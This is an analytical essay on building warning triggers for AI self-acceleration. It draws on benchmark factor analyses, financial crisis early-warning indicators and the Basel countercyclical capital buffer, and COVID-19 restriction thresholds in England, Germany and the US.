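Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to measure different things, such as coding, science and office work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on each of 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

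*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found almost the same thing across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation. The two studies themselves share a source, since both took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one dominant dimension in the data behind its 39-benchmark index. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

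The number of smaller factors is less clear. Zhu cites studies that found three and eight, and notes that the answer depends on the statistical rule as well as the data. Part of the dominant factor may also simply reflect the passage of time. Differences in release date account for about half of its variation, and adjusting for them lowers the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 75% to 60%, though the size of this drop is very uncertain. Any two indicators that rise over time will be correlated, so a regulator who wants to know whether they move together beyond this shared trend should compare their changes from quarter to quarter.

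The formula applies to the correlation between the benchmarks' *errors*. Their scores have a correlation of 0.79 partly because some models really are better than others, so it would be wrong to put 0.79 into the formula and conclude that the 12 benchmarks count as 1.2.

For a trigger, though, the general factor creates an error that all the benchmarks share. Anything that makes models better overall, such as more compute or a new training method that people invented, can speed up progress on most benchmarks at once. Acceleration on twelve benchmarks instead of one is better evidence that progress is accelerating, but hardly any better evidence that AI is the cause.

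### Counting sources instead of indicators

The first remedy is to write down where each indicator's data come from. Chan and colleagues cover many of the entries in this map:

| Indicator | Origin of the data | What outsiders can get without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress on a capability index | Tests of the company's models | Scores of public models |
| Research-task scores | Tests of the same models | Scores of public models |
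| Pretraining loss | Training records | Very little |
| Staff-reported speedup | Staff opinion | Very little |
| Success on tasks given to agents | Logs of agents' work | Very little |
| Share of compute that agents use | Internal computing records | Rough estimates from spending |
| Number of researchers | Staff records | Partial counts from public profiles |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Company accounts | Some of the figures, if the company publishes accounts |
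| Revenue | Company accounts | Published figures, for some companies |
| Purchases of chips and power | Records of suppliers and utilities | Whatever they publish or must report |

The rate of progress and the research-task scores both come from tests of the same models. Staff opinion and computing records are separate sources, so the dashboard's four signals draw on three sources of data. The company controls all three, so they count as only one source if the worry is that it might withhold or mislabel data.

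Metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses, as Chan and colleagues hope, only if those weaknesses differ. They say that experiments comparing people with AI share many problems with the benchmarks they use, such as unrealistic tasks. Measures of compute efficiency share other benchmark problems, such as tests that have become too easy. Benchmarks and these two metrics, three of the fourteen, could therefore mislead at the same time.

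Once the map exists, the regulator can combine the indicators within each source and then count how many sources give a warning. Five benchmarks that share a source would then count as one signal instead of five. With three separate sources, each as reliable as one of the original signals, a two-out-of-three rule has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2.8%. Four half-shared signals under the three-out-of-four rule do worse, with a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

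A map of the sources can't show a common source that nobody knows about, and someone has to decide how finely to divide the sources. A boom in AI investment could raise revenue, chip purchases, training compute and benchmark scores within the same year, even though the data on them come from different places.

### Looking for unlike sources

Evidence would add most if the company didn't produce it, or at least had separate reasons to get it right. Financial accounts are one candidate, because a company that misleads investors can face penalties unrelated to AI safety, but they mostly describe the business. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in 2026 so far.

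That looks like acceleration, but Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the growth rate of the total rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5x a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

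Purchases of chips and electricity come early, and they are harder for an AI company to misreport because suppliers and utilities have records of them. But the same chips can train models, run research agents or serve customers, and an electricity meter can't distinguish these uses.

Embedded evaluators can see what the chips are used for. METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far, and METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But an evaluator who analyses the company's records gives a second opinion on the same source. To add a second source, the evaluator must produce new data, for example by choosing and running tests on internal models or interviewing staff the company did not select.

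Whistleblowers may reveal what a company chose not to show an evaluator. But they are rare, so the absence of reports from them is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and two employees who have read the same internal memo count as one source. A legal demand for documents would be more systematic. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would help if the company had disclosed information selectively, but not if its own measurements were wrong.

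Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with figures such as compute allocation and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Totals reduce the effect of one company's error, but they can also hide one company that is accelerating while the others are not, so a regulator would need to see each company's figures even if the public did not.

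### When correlated signals still help

Correlated signals can still be worth having, because averaging them reduces the error specific to each one, though not the error they share. Suppose each estimate of the rate of progress typically has a shared error of 0.3 and a separate error of 0.6. One estimate is then typically off by √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67. The average of four is off by 0.42 and the average of a hundred by 0.31, but adding more estimates can't bring the error below 0.3.

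In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, then tested how well it predicted METR's time horizons for models they had held back. The combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for a comparison. Six of the 18 did better than the combined score, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and very high correlations are easy to get from so few.

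Combining benchmarks seems to remove a good deal of noise, but it can't remove an error they all share, such as the uneven units that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, finds in every measure of AI. If points become easier to gain at the top of every benchmark, their average will show an acceleration that isn't there.

Two signals that were highly correlated in the past may also stop moving together. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, that is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month of progress, but shows a big jump on a test of how well it can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately chose not to give the model broad general skills, since it was for internal use only. A trigger for self-acceleration needs to catch a model built to do AI research, but a regulator who had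 dropped the research test as redundant would have seen only about a month of progress on the index.

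## How do financial regulators combine warning signs of a crisis?

Financial crises have happened often enough for economists to test warning systems against them. Since the 1990s, they have compared dozens of indicators with past crises, and bank regulators have built one of those indicators into an international rule. This work shows how much combining signals helps in practice, when the signals are noisy and their errors overlap.

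### Scoring one indicator

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, pioneered a method called signal extraction. The method tracks indicators such as exports each month. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a currency crisis may begin within the next 24 months. A currency crisis is a sharp fall in a currency's value, a heavy loss of the foreign reserves used to defend it, or both. In 1999, Kaminsky and Reinhart extended the work to banking crises.

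Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, lays out the scoring as a table in which every month belongs to one of four cells:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: good signal | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: missed signal | D: correct silence |

The hit rate is A/(A + C) and the false alarm rate is B/(B + D). The *noise-to-signal ratio* is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, so lower is better.

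Suppose that 40 of 200 months come shortly before a crisis. An indicator signals in 30 of those 40 months and in 20 of the 160 calm ones. Its hit rate is 0.75, its false alarm rate is 0.125, and its noise-to-signal ratio is 0.125 / 0.75 = 0.17. An indicator that signaled at random would have a ratio of about 1. The inverse of the ratio is the likelihood ratio of a signal, so a signal here is six times as likely before a crisis as in calm months.

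To choose the threshold, researchers try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest ratio. They usually define the threshold by rank, such as the most extreme 10% of a country's own readings, because a 30% fall in share prices may be routine in a small emerging market but alarming in a rich country. Under the conventional 24-month window, which Edison calls somewhat arbitrary, a signal 25 months before a crisis counts as a false alarm.

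A low noise-to-signal ratio can be misleading, because an indicator can achieve one by rarely signalling. The real exchange rate, the value of a currency adjusted for inflation at home and abroad, is the best indicator of currency crises in these studies. *Currency and Banking Crises* (Kaminsky, 2000) gives it a ratio of 0.2, but it signalled in only 27% of the months before a crisis. In Edison's larger sample, it ranked first by noise-to-signal ratio but 15th by the share of crises it signalled at least once.

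A *loss function* avoids this problem by stating how much each kind of error matters. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *Real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, use this one:

loss = θ × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the weight the regulator gives to missing a crisis. Suppose that, with a stricter threshold, the indicator in the example signals in only 10 of the 40 pre-crisis months and 4 of the 160 calm ones. The noise-to-signal ratio improves from 0.17 to 0.10. But if θ is 0.5, the loss rises from 0.19 to 0.39, because the indicator now misses three-quarters of the pre-crisis months. The stricter threshold gives a lower loss only if θ is below one-sixth.

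The regulator could also ignore the indicator and never act, which gives a loss of θ. If θ is 0.1, that loss is 0.10, lower than the 0.14 from using the original threshold. So a regulator who puts a lot of weight on avoiding false alarms may be better off without an indicator that seems useful.

### Adding signals together

Kaminsky tested four ways of combining warning signals into an index, using data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995 that covered 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises. The first and simplest index counts the signals. The second counts extreme signals twice. The third includes any signal from the current month or the previous eight, since trouble in exports, output and reserves rarely shows up in the same month. The fourth weights each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so an indicator with a ratio of 0.2 adds 5 to the index when it fires and one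 with a ratio of 0.5 adds 2.

Kaminsky converted each index into a probability of crisis and scored the forecasts. The score is the average of 2 × (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a crisis followed and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Forecast | Currency: calm months | Currency: pre-crisis months | Banking: calm months | Banking: crisis months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
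| Same probability every month | 0.173 | 1.008 | 0.024 | 1.620 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.115 | 0.979 | 0.018 | 1.589 |
| Count of signals | 0.113 | 0.965 | 0.025 | 1.436 |
| Extreme signals count twice | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.025 | 1.458 |
| Signals from the last nine months | 0.121 | 0.944 | 0.024 | 1.427 |
| Weighted by inverse noise | 0.110 | 0.862 | 0.024 | 1.309 |

For currency crises, counting signals was hardly better than using the real exchange rate alone. Weighting them improved the pre-crisis score by 12%, which is a small gain in practice. A forecaster who always put the chance of a crisis at 30% in the months before one would score about the same as the real exchange rate, and one who always put it at 34% would match the weighted index. For banking crises, the weighted index was 18% better than the real exchange rate in crisis months but a third worse in calm ones. The banking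 figures overstate how well every method predicts crises, because the "crisis months" include the year after a crisis began.

The weights in Kaminsky's index could probably be better. The likelihood-ratio score adds the logarithms of the ratios, while Kaminsky's index adds the ratios themselves, which gives weak indicators too much influence. Short-term foreign debt, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.9, is almost uninformative about currency crises, yet it gets a weight of 1.1, over a fifth of the real exchange rate's 5. With logarithms, its weight would be about a fifteenth of the real exchange rate's. The index also ignores the absence of a signal, but that matters less. The real exchange rate gives no signal in 73% of pre-crisis months and 96% of calm ones, so the absence of a signal from it is only weak evidence of safety.

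Kaminsky tested the index on the Asian crisis of 1997, using data that had not been used to fit it. The estimated probability of a currency crisis rose to about 100% in Thailand, 80% in the Philippines and 70% in Malaysia. In Indonesia, few indicators fired and the probability hardly moved, although the system should have caught the crisis there. Kaminsky describes the index's accuracy in 1996 and 1997 as much the same as before, which is true of the pre-crisis months, but the score in calm months worsened from 0.110 to 0.188.

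Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, ranked the indicators again using data on 25 countries, 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. The order barely changed, which is some evidence that the ranking is reliable. They also found banking crises much harder to predict than currency crises. A signal from the real exchange rate raised the probability of a currency crisis by 35 percentage points, to 62%. For banking crises, 11 of the 15 monthly indicators raised the probability by less than 5 points.

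The probabilities varied much more between studies than the ranking did. At the top of Kaminsky's weighted index, the chance of a currency crisis was 96%. Edison built the same kind of index for 28 countries, with somewhat different indicators and crisis dates, but the highest probability was 50%.

Even the list of past crises depended on which years the data covered. Edison's method defines a crisis as an extreme movement compared with a country's own average. With data up to April 1995, Malaysia had had five crises. When Edison added the years to 1999, all five disappeared and the method identified only the 1997 crisis, because that crash was large enough to raise the threshold for an extreme movement.

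### Requiring two signals at once

In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, Borio and Lowe (2002) argued that a boom in credit or in share prices may be harmless on its own, and that the danger of a banking crisis comes from having both together. They also thought that vulnerability builds up over years, so they measured how far credit had risen above its long-run trend instead of how fast it grew in one year. To keep the test realistic, they calculated each year's trend only from data up to that year.

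Their sample had 34 countries and 38 crises. These are the results for crises within one year:

| Signal | Share of crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Credit at least 4 points above trend, as a percentage of GDP | 79% | 0.24 |
| Share prices at least 40% above trend | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both | 42% | 0.13 |
| Both, and investment above trend | 34% | 0.12 |

Requiring both signals nearly halved the noise-to-signal ratio, but it also nearly halved the share of crises caught. Several of the missed crises were in Latin America and South-East Asia, where share prices had not boomed. Property prices may have boomed, but most countries had no usable data on them. Adding investment as a third condition missed more crises and barely reduced the noise.

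Whether the joint rule is an improvement depends on how the regulator weighs missed crises against false alarms. Credit alone missed 21% of crises and gave false alarms 18% of the time. The joint rule missed 58% and gave false alarms a little under 5% of the time. If the two rates matter equally, credit alone is clearly better. The joint rule is better only if the regulator gives the false alarm rate almost three times as much weight as the miss rate. Borio and Lowe suggest that this weighting will differ between institutions. A bank supervisor who tightens standards needlessly may face little criticism, while a central bank that raises interest rates to stop an imaginary boom will face a lot.

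The two signals' false alarms also tended to coincide. Borrowing gave false alarms 18% of the time and share prices 15%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have given false alarms together in only 0.18 × 0.15 = 2.7% of cases. The actual rate was nearly twice that, presumably because optimism raises both borrowing and share prices.

Later researchers used machine learning to search for useful combinations of indicators. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, used data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. Most of their machine-learning models predicted unseen crises better than logistic regression, a standard method that gives each indicator a fixed weight. In *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019) studied advanced economies over 45 years and found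 that machine-learning models fitted past crises very closely but predicted later ones worse than logistic regression. Flexible models need many examples, and crises are scarce even in a century and a half of data. On this evidence, it would be hard for a regulator to defend a complicated model if a bank challenged it legally.

### One number and a duty to explain

After the 2008 crisis, regulators had to turn this research into a rule. They chose one main indicator and left the rest to judgement, although they use several indicators for other purposes, such as scoring how important a bank is to the financial system.

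The rule concerns bank capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses. Under the *countercyclical capital buffer*, banks build up extra capital during a credit boom and may use it when the boom ends. The details are in the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the body that sets international standards for banks. Each country first calculates its *credit-to-GDP gap*:

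gap = (credit to households and firms / GDP × 100) − long-run trend of the same ratio

The guide then converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. The buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 points and 2.5% for gaps of 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is 1.25%. A small error in the gap therefore changes the buffer only slightly.

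The Basel Committee considered many other indicators, but the credit gap did best overall. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends well before banks got into trouble, so using them would have ended the buffer too early. Bank profits gave a good warning in a few cases but a poor one in most. The extra interest that risky companies pay worked well before 2008, but in the United States it would have made the mild recession of 2001 look worse than the banking troubles around 1990.

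The Committee's figures for the United Kingdom show how the guide would have worked before the crisis of 2007:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
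| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, but the full buffer, or nearly all of it, could still have been in place when the crisis began. The gap is a very poor guide to when to release the buffer, however. It kept growing until 2009, partly because GDP was falling, so a regulator who followed the formula would have held the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it. The Committee therefore tells regulators to release the buffer promptly based on other evidence, and a release takes effect immediately.

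The Committee also lists the gaps before 24 past banking crises. The average gap in the year before the crisis was above 10 in fifteen cases, between 2 and 10 in four, and below 2 in five. That is a good record, but it isn't an independent test, because the Committee knew about these crises when it chose the thresholds of 2 and 10.

The result is guided discretion. Regulators must calculate the guide and publish it regularly, but they may set a different buffer if they explain why. They may also consider anything else they find useful, including asset prices, borrowers' ability to repay and surveys of lenders, and they need not give the guide the most weight. The Committee expects regulators to decide on the buffer at least every quarter and comment publicly at least once a year.

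### How regulators used their discretion

Regulators have set buffers both above and below the guide's recommendations. By the end of 2019, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark had buffers of 1%, although the guide recommended zero for each. China and Canada had gaps above 10 in 2016 but kept their buffers at zero. Regulators matched the guide mostly when both were at zero, which is weak evidence that the guide influenced them.

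Regulators had good reason to override the guide in countries that had just had a large boom, because a long boom raises the trend as well as the ratio. The British trend rose from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to 150% in mid-2009. Credit could then grow quickly for years from its post-crisis low before it exceeded the inflated trend.

COVID-19 exposed a more basic limit of credit indicators, since none could have predicted a shock caused by a virus. Many countries released their buffers in 2020, the first time regulators had used them widely in a downturn, but countries that had kept theirs at zero because the guide was zero had nothing to release. Some regulators now keep the buffer above zero even in normal times. The United Kingdom adopted this approach before the pandemic and aims for 2% when risks are neither high nor low. Several other countries have followed since 2020, and the Basel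 Committee endorsed the general idea in 2022. Banks bear the cost of the extra capital in quiet years, but the system no longer depends entirely on regulators spotting danger in time.

Regulators can now also apply the buffer to a single sector, such as home loans. This is useful because a boom confined to housing might barely change the national ratio. Guidelines published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, describe this version.

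### Revisions, surprises and inaction

The credit gap has many critics. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, compared real-time estimates of the US gap with later estimates and found that the revisions were often as large as the gap itself. This was mainly because the trend at the end of a data series is hard to estimate and shifts as later data arrive. Corrections to the underlying statistics mattered less.

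The Basel Committee treats the guide as only a starting point, so regulators can allow for data revisions. The problem with the trend has a better answer. The guide uses only the data available up to each quarter, and that rough figure should be judged by whether it gave warning of crises, not by whether it matches a trend drawn with hindsight. On the whole it did give warning. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms have merit but finds the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. Still, an average over many countries gives little support to a regulator who has to defend a particular buffer in a particular quarter.

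Rose and Spiegel raised a more serious doubt in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (2009). They tested whether more than sixty possible causes could explain why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. Most of the commonly cited causes had no clear link to how badly a country was hit. They concluded that early warning systems deserve scepticism, since these systems must also predict when a crisis will happen.

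Part of the explanation is that a crisis can spread from other countries. In the year before their banks got into trouble, the average gap was 53 in Ireland, 20 in the Netherlands and about 12 in the United States, all well above the guide's maximum. It was 1 in Switzerland, −6 in Japan and −11 in Germany, where the Committee attributes the trouble to banks' exposures abroad. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009) tested the earlier credit and asset-price indicators on the 2008 crisis and found them fairly successful for several banking systems, including the American one, though cross-border exposures complicated the results. So Rose and Spiegel are right that a German regulator could not have foreseen the crisis from domestic indicators, but that doesn't mean the indicators were useless everywhere.

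The buffer partly solves this problem. A bank's requirement is the weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends. If a German bank had 30% of its loans in a country with a 2.5% buffer and the rest in countries with none, it would need a buffer of 0.75%.

A warning also has to lead to action. The American gap was above 6.9 in every quarter of the five years before the crisis, and Ireland's averaged almost 13 as early as the fifth year before. Borio and Lowe had published their thresholds in 2002, so anyone could have done the calculation, but no rule required regulators to respond. The duty to publish and explain now makes it harder for regulators to stay silent, though it can't force them to act. China and Canada did not use the buffer in 2016, and no banking crisis followed in the next few years. Their regulators may have judged well or been lucky. One case can't show which,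 and that uncertainty makes it easy to ignore the next warning.

### What a regulator of AI could borrow

The sliding scale is probably the most useful feature to copy. Suppose an AI company had to reserve part of its research compute for safety testing, and the share rose steadily from zero when progress was 1.5 times its old rate to 20% when it was 2.5 times. The company would have to reserve 9.4% at 1.97 times and 10.6% at 2.03 times, so nobody would have much reason to argue over which side of 2 it was on.

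Compulsory publication would also help. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public only that its figure was below 2. A rule like Basel's would have required it to publish the figure and explain its decision, but would have left the decision to Anthropic.

Warning triggers for AI would need different timing. Banks get a year to build up capital, but by METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about tenfold in that year. Banking rules also tighten slowly and loosen immediately, because banks might otherwise stop lending in a crisis. With AI, the danger is that development continues, so restrictions should take effect quickly and end only after careful review. For the same reason, some precautions, such as strong security, are worth requiring all the time, as regulators now do with the capital buffer.

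The statistics are the hardest part to transfer to AI. Kaminsky and Edison each had at least 70 currency crises to work with, and their estimates of the highest risk still differed widely, at 96% and 50%. Dangerous AI self-acceleration has no agreed past case. A regulator could learn how often an indicator gives false alarms by watching it through several years of safe quarters. But the noise-to-signal ratio divides the false alarm rate by the hit rate, which the regulator could not measure without at least one dangerous period on record.

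## What happened when COVID-19 restrictions were tied to indicators?

Bank regulators may wait years to learn whether a warning was right. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials usually knew within weeks. Governments tied restrictions to indicators in many ways, and these four systems range from open judgement to a single fixed line:

| System | Inputs | How officials combined them | What followed |
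|---|---|---|---|
| England's tiers, October to December 2020 | Cases, cases among over-60s, growth in cases, share of tests that were positive, pressure on hospitals | Ministers' judgement, with no published cut-offs | Legal restrictions by area |
| Germany's "emergency brake", April to June 2021 | Cases | One main threshold in a statute | Automatic legal restrictions by district |
| US Community Levels, from February 2022 | Cases, hospital admissions, occupied beds | A fixed rule with three levels | Recommendations, mainly on masks |
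| Austin's staged alerts, from 2020 | Hospital admissions | Thresholds chosen by simulation | Local guidance and restrictions |

### England's unpublished cut-offs

England introduced three tiers of restrictions on 14 October 2020. In the lowest tier, people could meet in groups of up to six and pubs had to close at 10 p.m. In the highest, households could not mix indoors, and pubs could open only if they served meals. In November the government published the five indicators it would use to place areas in tiers but no cut-offs, arguing that officials had to read the indicators together and in context.

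That is a reasonable point, since the same case rate is more dangerous in care homes than in student halls. But it meant nobody outside government could work out which tier an area belonged in, and the placement became negotiable.

The worst dispute was with Greater Manchester in October. Ministers wanted the region in the top tier, but its mayor, Andy Burnham, and the council leaders would not agree without more money for people who would lose income. They lowered their request from £90 million to £65 million, the government offered £60 million, and the talks collapsed on 20 October. The government imposed the top tier three days later. Ministers had also pointed to the growing number of hospital patients, while local leaders replied that intensive care was about as full as usual for the season. A published cut-off would have settled the disagreement about hospital data.

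Burnham later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that ministers had punished the region for resisting. Without cut-offs, ministers had no good way to disprove this. The suspicion returned in December, when they kept Greater Manchester in the top tier although its case rate had fallen below the English average. Hospital pressure may have justified the decision, but outsiders couldn't tell how much weight ministers had given it.

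Even well-chosen cut-offs would not have made the October tiers work, because the restrictions were too weak. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned on the day they were announced that the basic measures in the top tier would not be enough. Davies and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the middle tier reduced transmission by about 2% and the top tier by about 10%. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.3 others, a 10% reduction lowers that to 1.17, and the epidemic keeps growing. The government's scientific advisers had suggested a short national lockdown on 21 September, but England did not lock down until 5 November, three weeks after the tiers began. In its 2025 report on political decision-making, the inquiry described the UK's response as "too little, too late" and criticised the weak restrictions of that autumn.

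### Germany's single number

Germany adopted a fixed legal threshold after a looser agreement had failed. In March 2021 the federal government and the states agreed to reverse their reopening wherever weekly cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people, but several states delayed or made exceptions. Parliament then wrote the number into the Infection Protection Act. From 23 April, a district that was above 100 for three days in a row came under restrictions two days later, including a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings. The restrictions ended once the district had been below 100 for five working days in a row. No official had to decide when to impose or lift them, and the longer wait for release kept districts from moving in and out of restrictions with every small change in cases.

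The national rate was about 160 when the brake took effect and fell below 100 in mid-May. It is hard to know how much the brake contributed, because infections may already have been levelling off, and vaccination and warmer weather also helped.

Critics argued that a case rate was too crude a basis for a curfew, since it depends on how many people get tested and doesn't show how full hospitals are. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfew and contact limits in November 2021, and upheld school closures in a separate decision. The judges considered the restrictions serious but proportionate, given what parliament could have known in April. They accepted the case rate as an early sign of where the epidemic was heading, and gave parliament more room for judgement because the science was uncertain. The restrictions were also temporary and applied only where the local rate was high.

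By then parliament had changed its main indicator from cases to hospital admissions, because 100 cases led to far fewer hospital patients after mass vaccination than before. Its September 2021 law also included cases, intensive care capacity and vaccination as indicators. On 18 November, a day before the court's decision, federal and state leaders agreed to tighten rules at 3, 6 and 9 weekly admissions per 100,000 people. But many hospital reports arrived late, so the first published figures were well below the final ones.

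The court's ruling and parliament's change of mind are compatible, because a threshold can be a sensible choice when lawmakers adopt it and a poor one five months later. Statutes are slow to amend, so Germany was fortunate that the brake expired on 30 June, before the number had lost much of its meaning.

### The US rule and its jump

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) faced the same problem with case counts. Its earlier map of "community transmission" used cases and the share of tests that were positive. As more people tested at home, the official count missed more infections. If laboratories had recorded half of all infections at first and a fifth later, a reported rate of 200 would have represented 400 infections at first and 1,000 later. Immunity, by contrast, made the same reported rate less serious, because each infection became less likely to put someone in hospital.

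In February 2022, CDC replaced the map with Community Levels. CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) sets out the rule, in which the worse of the two hospital readings counts:

| Weekly cases per 100,000 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Under 10 weekly admissions per 100,000 and under 10% of beds | 10 to 19.9 admissions or 10% to 14.9% of beds | At least 20 admissions or 15% of beds |
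| 200 or more | Not possible | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | At least 10 admissions or 10% of beds |

"Beds" means the share of staffed hospital beds that COVID-19 patients occupy. At the high level, CDC recommended that everyone wear a mask in indoor public places. This was only advice, and CDC told local officials they could act earlier on other evidence, such as a dangerous new variant.

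The rule has a jump at 200 cases, so a county with 12 weekly admissions per 100,000 and few occupied beds moves from medium to high when cases rise from 199 to 200.

CDC's *U.S. COVID-19 Community Levels by County Map* (2022) shows two neighbouring Georgia counties, McIntosh and Glynn, close to this line on 3 March 2022. Both had 15.9 admissions, because CDC calculated hospital figures for areas that can span several counties. McIntosh was rated medium with 194.74 cases per 100,000, while Glynn was rated high with 215.73. McIntosh has only about 14,400 residents, so its rate came from 28 cases, and one more case would have moved it to high.

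Under the same rule, much larger differences in case rates elsewhere had little effect on the level. Nome in Alaska had 2,149 cases per 100,000, ten times Glynn's rate, but was rated medium because it had only 7.7 admissions. Baker County in Georgia reported no cases and 2.8 admissions but was rated high, so under the rule COVID-19 patients must have occupied at least 15% of beds in its hospital area. These results follow from the aim of protecting hospitals, but they would have puzzled anyone who used the map to judge their own chance of infection.

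### The day the map changed

CDC changed its mask rule on 25 February 2022. Science News' *How to interpret the CDC’s new mask guidelines* reports that 91% of counties had high or substantial transmission that week under the old rule, so CDC recommended masks there. Under the new rule, 37.3% of counties were rated high. Johnson and Stobbe (2022), in *The CDC says healthy people can stop wearing masks*, put the old figure at over 95%. By either figure, CDC dropped its general advice to wear masks in more than half of US counties in one day, although the virus had not changed. Campbell County in Wyoming, for example, went from high transmission to the lowest Community Level.

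CDC had good reasons for the change. The old warning covered over 90% of counties, so it gave people almost no information about where the danger was, and Johnson and Stobbe describe states and school districts that were already ignoring it. CDC had also tested the new rule on data from past waves.

But the timing made it look as if CDC had decided to end masking and then added a formula. At the agency's press briefing, a reporter objected that the rules in force that morning would have recommended masks in nearly all of California (CDC, 2022). Rochelle Walensky, the agency's director, replied that the aim was now to prevent severe disease and protect hospitals, and that anyone could still choose to wear a mask. Her answer explained the new rule but didn't help people who had understood the old one as advice on avoiding infection.

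Some of the difference also came from falling admissions. By CDC's figures, about a third of counties would have been low or medium under the new rule a week earlier, compared with more than half on the day of the announcement. If CDC had published both maps for a few weeks before switching, people could have seen how much of the difference came from the new rule and how much from admissions.

Changing a trigger can also change the rules that other governments have tied to it. Another reporter pointed out that Los Angeles County had tied its mask mandate to CDC's old recommendations. A county that does this saves some work but gives up control over when its mandate ends.

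### Did Community Levels predict deaths?

CDC's own tests were moderately encouraging. The agency compared counties at different levels and calculated how often the county at the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect rule would score 1. The chosen design averaged 0.81 over four outcomes but scored only about 0.7 for deaths. Most versions CDC tried did about equally well. In one comparison, adding cases to the two hospital indicators raised the average from 0.79 to 0.81. CDC chose its thresholds using the same data, from March 2021 to January 2022, so these scores probably slightly overstate how well the rule predicts outcomes.

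In 2022, Salomon and Bilinski independently tested how well Community Levels would have predicted deaths during the delta and omicron waves. Elevated mortality followed about 70% of county-level warnings, according to the summary of their results in *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues, 2022).

The 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds because high mortality was common. If high mortality followed in about half of all county-weeks, a random warning would be right half the time. Raising the probability from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3, whereas each signal in the invented four-signal dashboard multiplied them by 8. The 70% figure also doesn't show how many dangerous weeks the rule missed.

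A later study gives a fuller picture. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, defined high mortality as more than one death per 100,000 people per week and tried to predict it three weeks ahead. They chose the best fixed thresholds for several combinations of indicators, using readings from April to December 2021, and then tested these on January to September 2022. These are the results for US states, when a miss and a false alarm count equally:

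| Rule | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed thresholds, for each combination of indicators | 83% to 87% | 45% to 68% |
| Community Levels | 64% | 71% |
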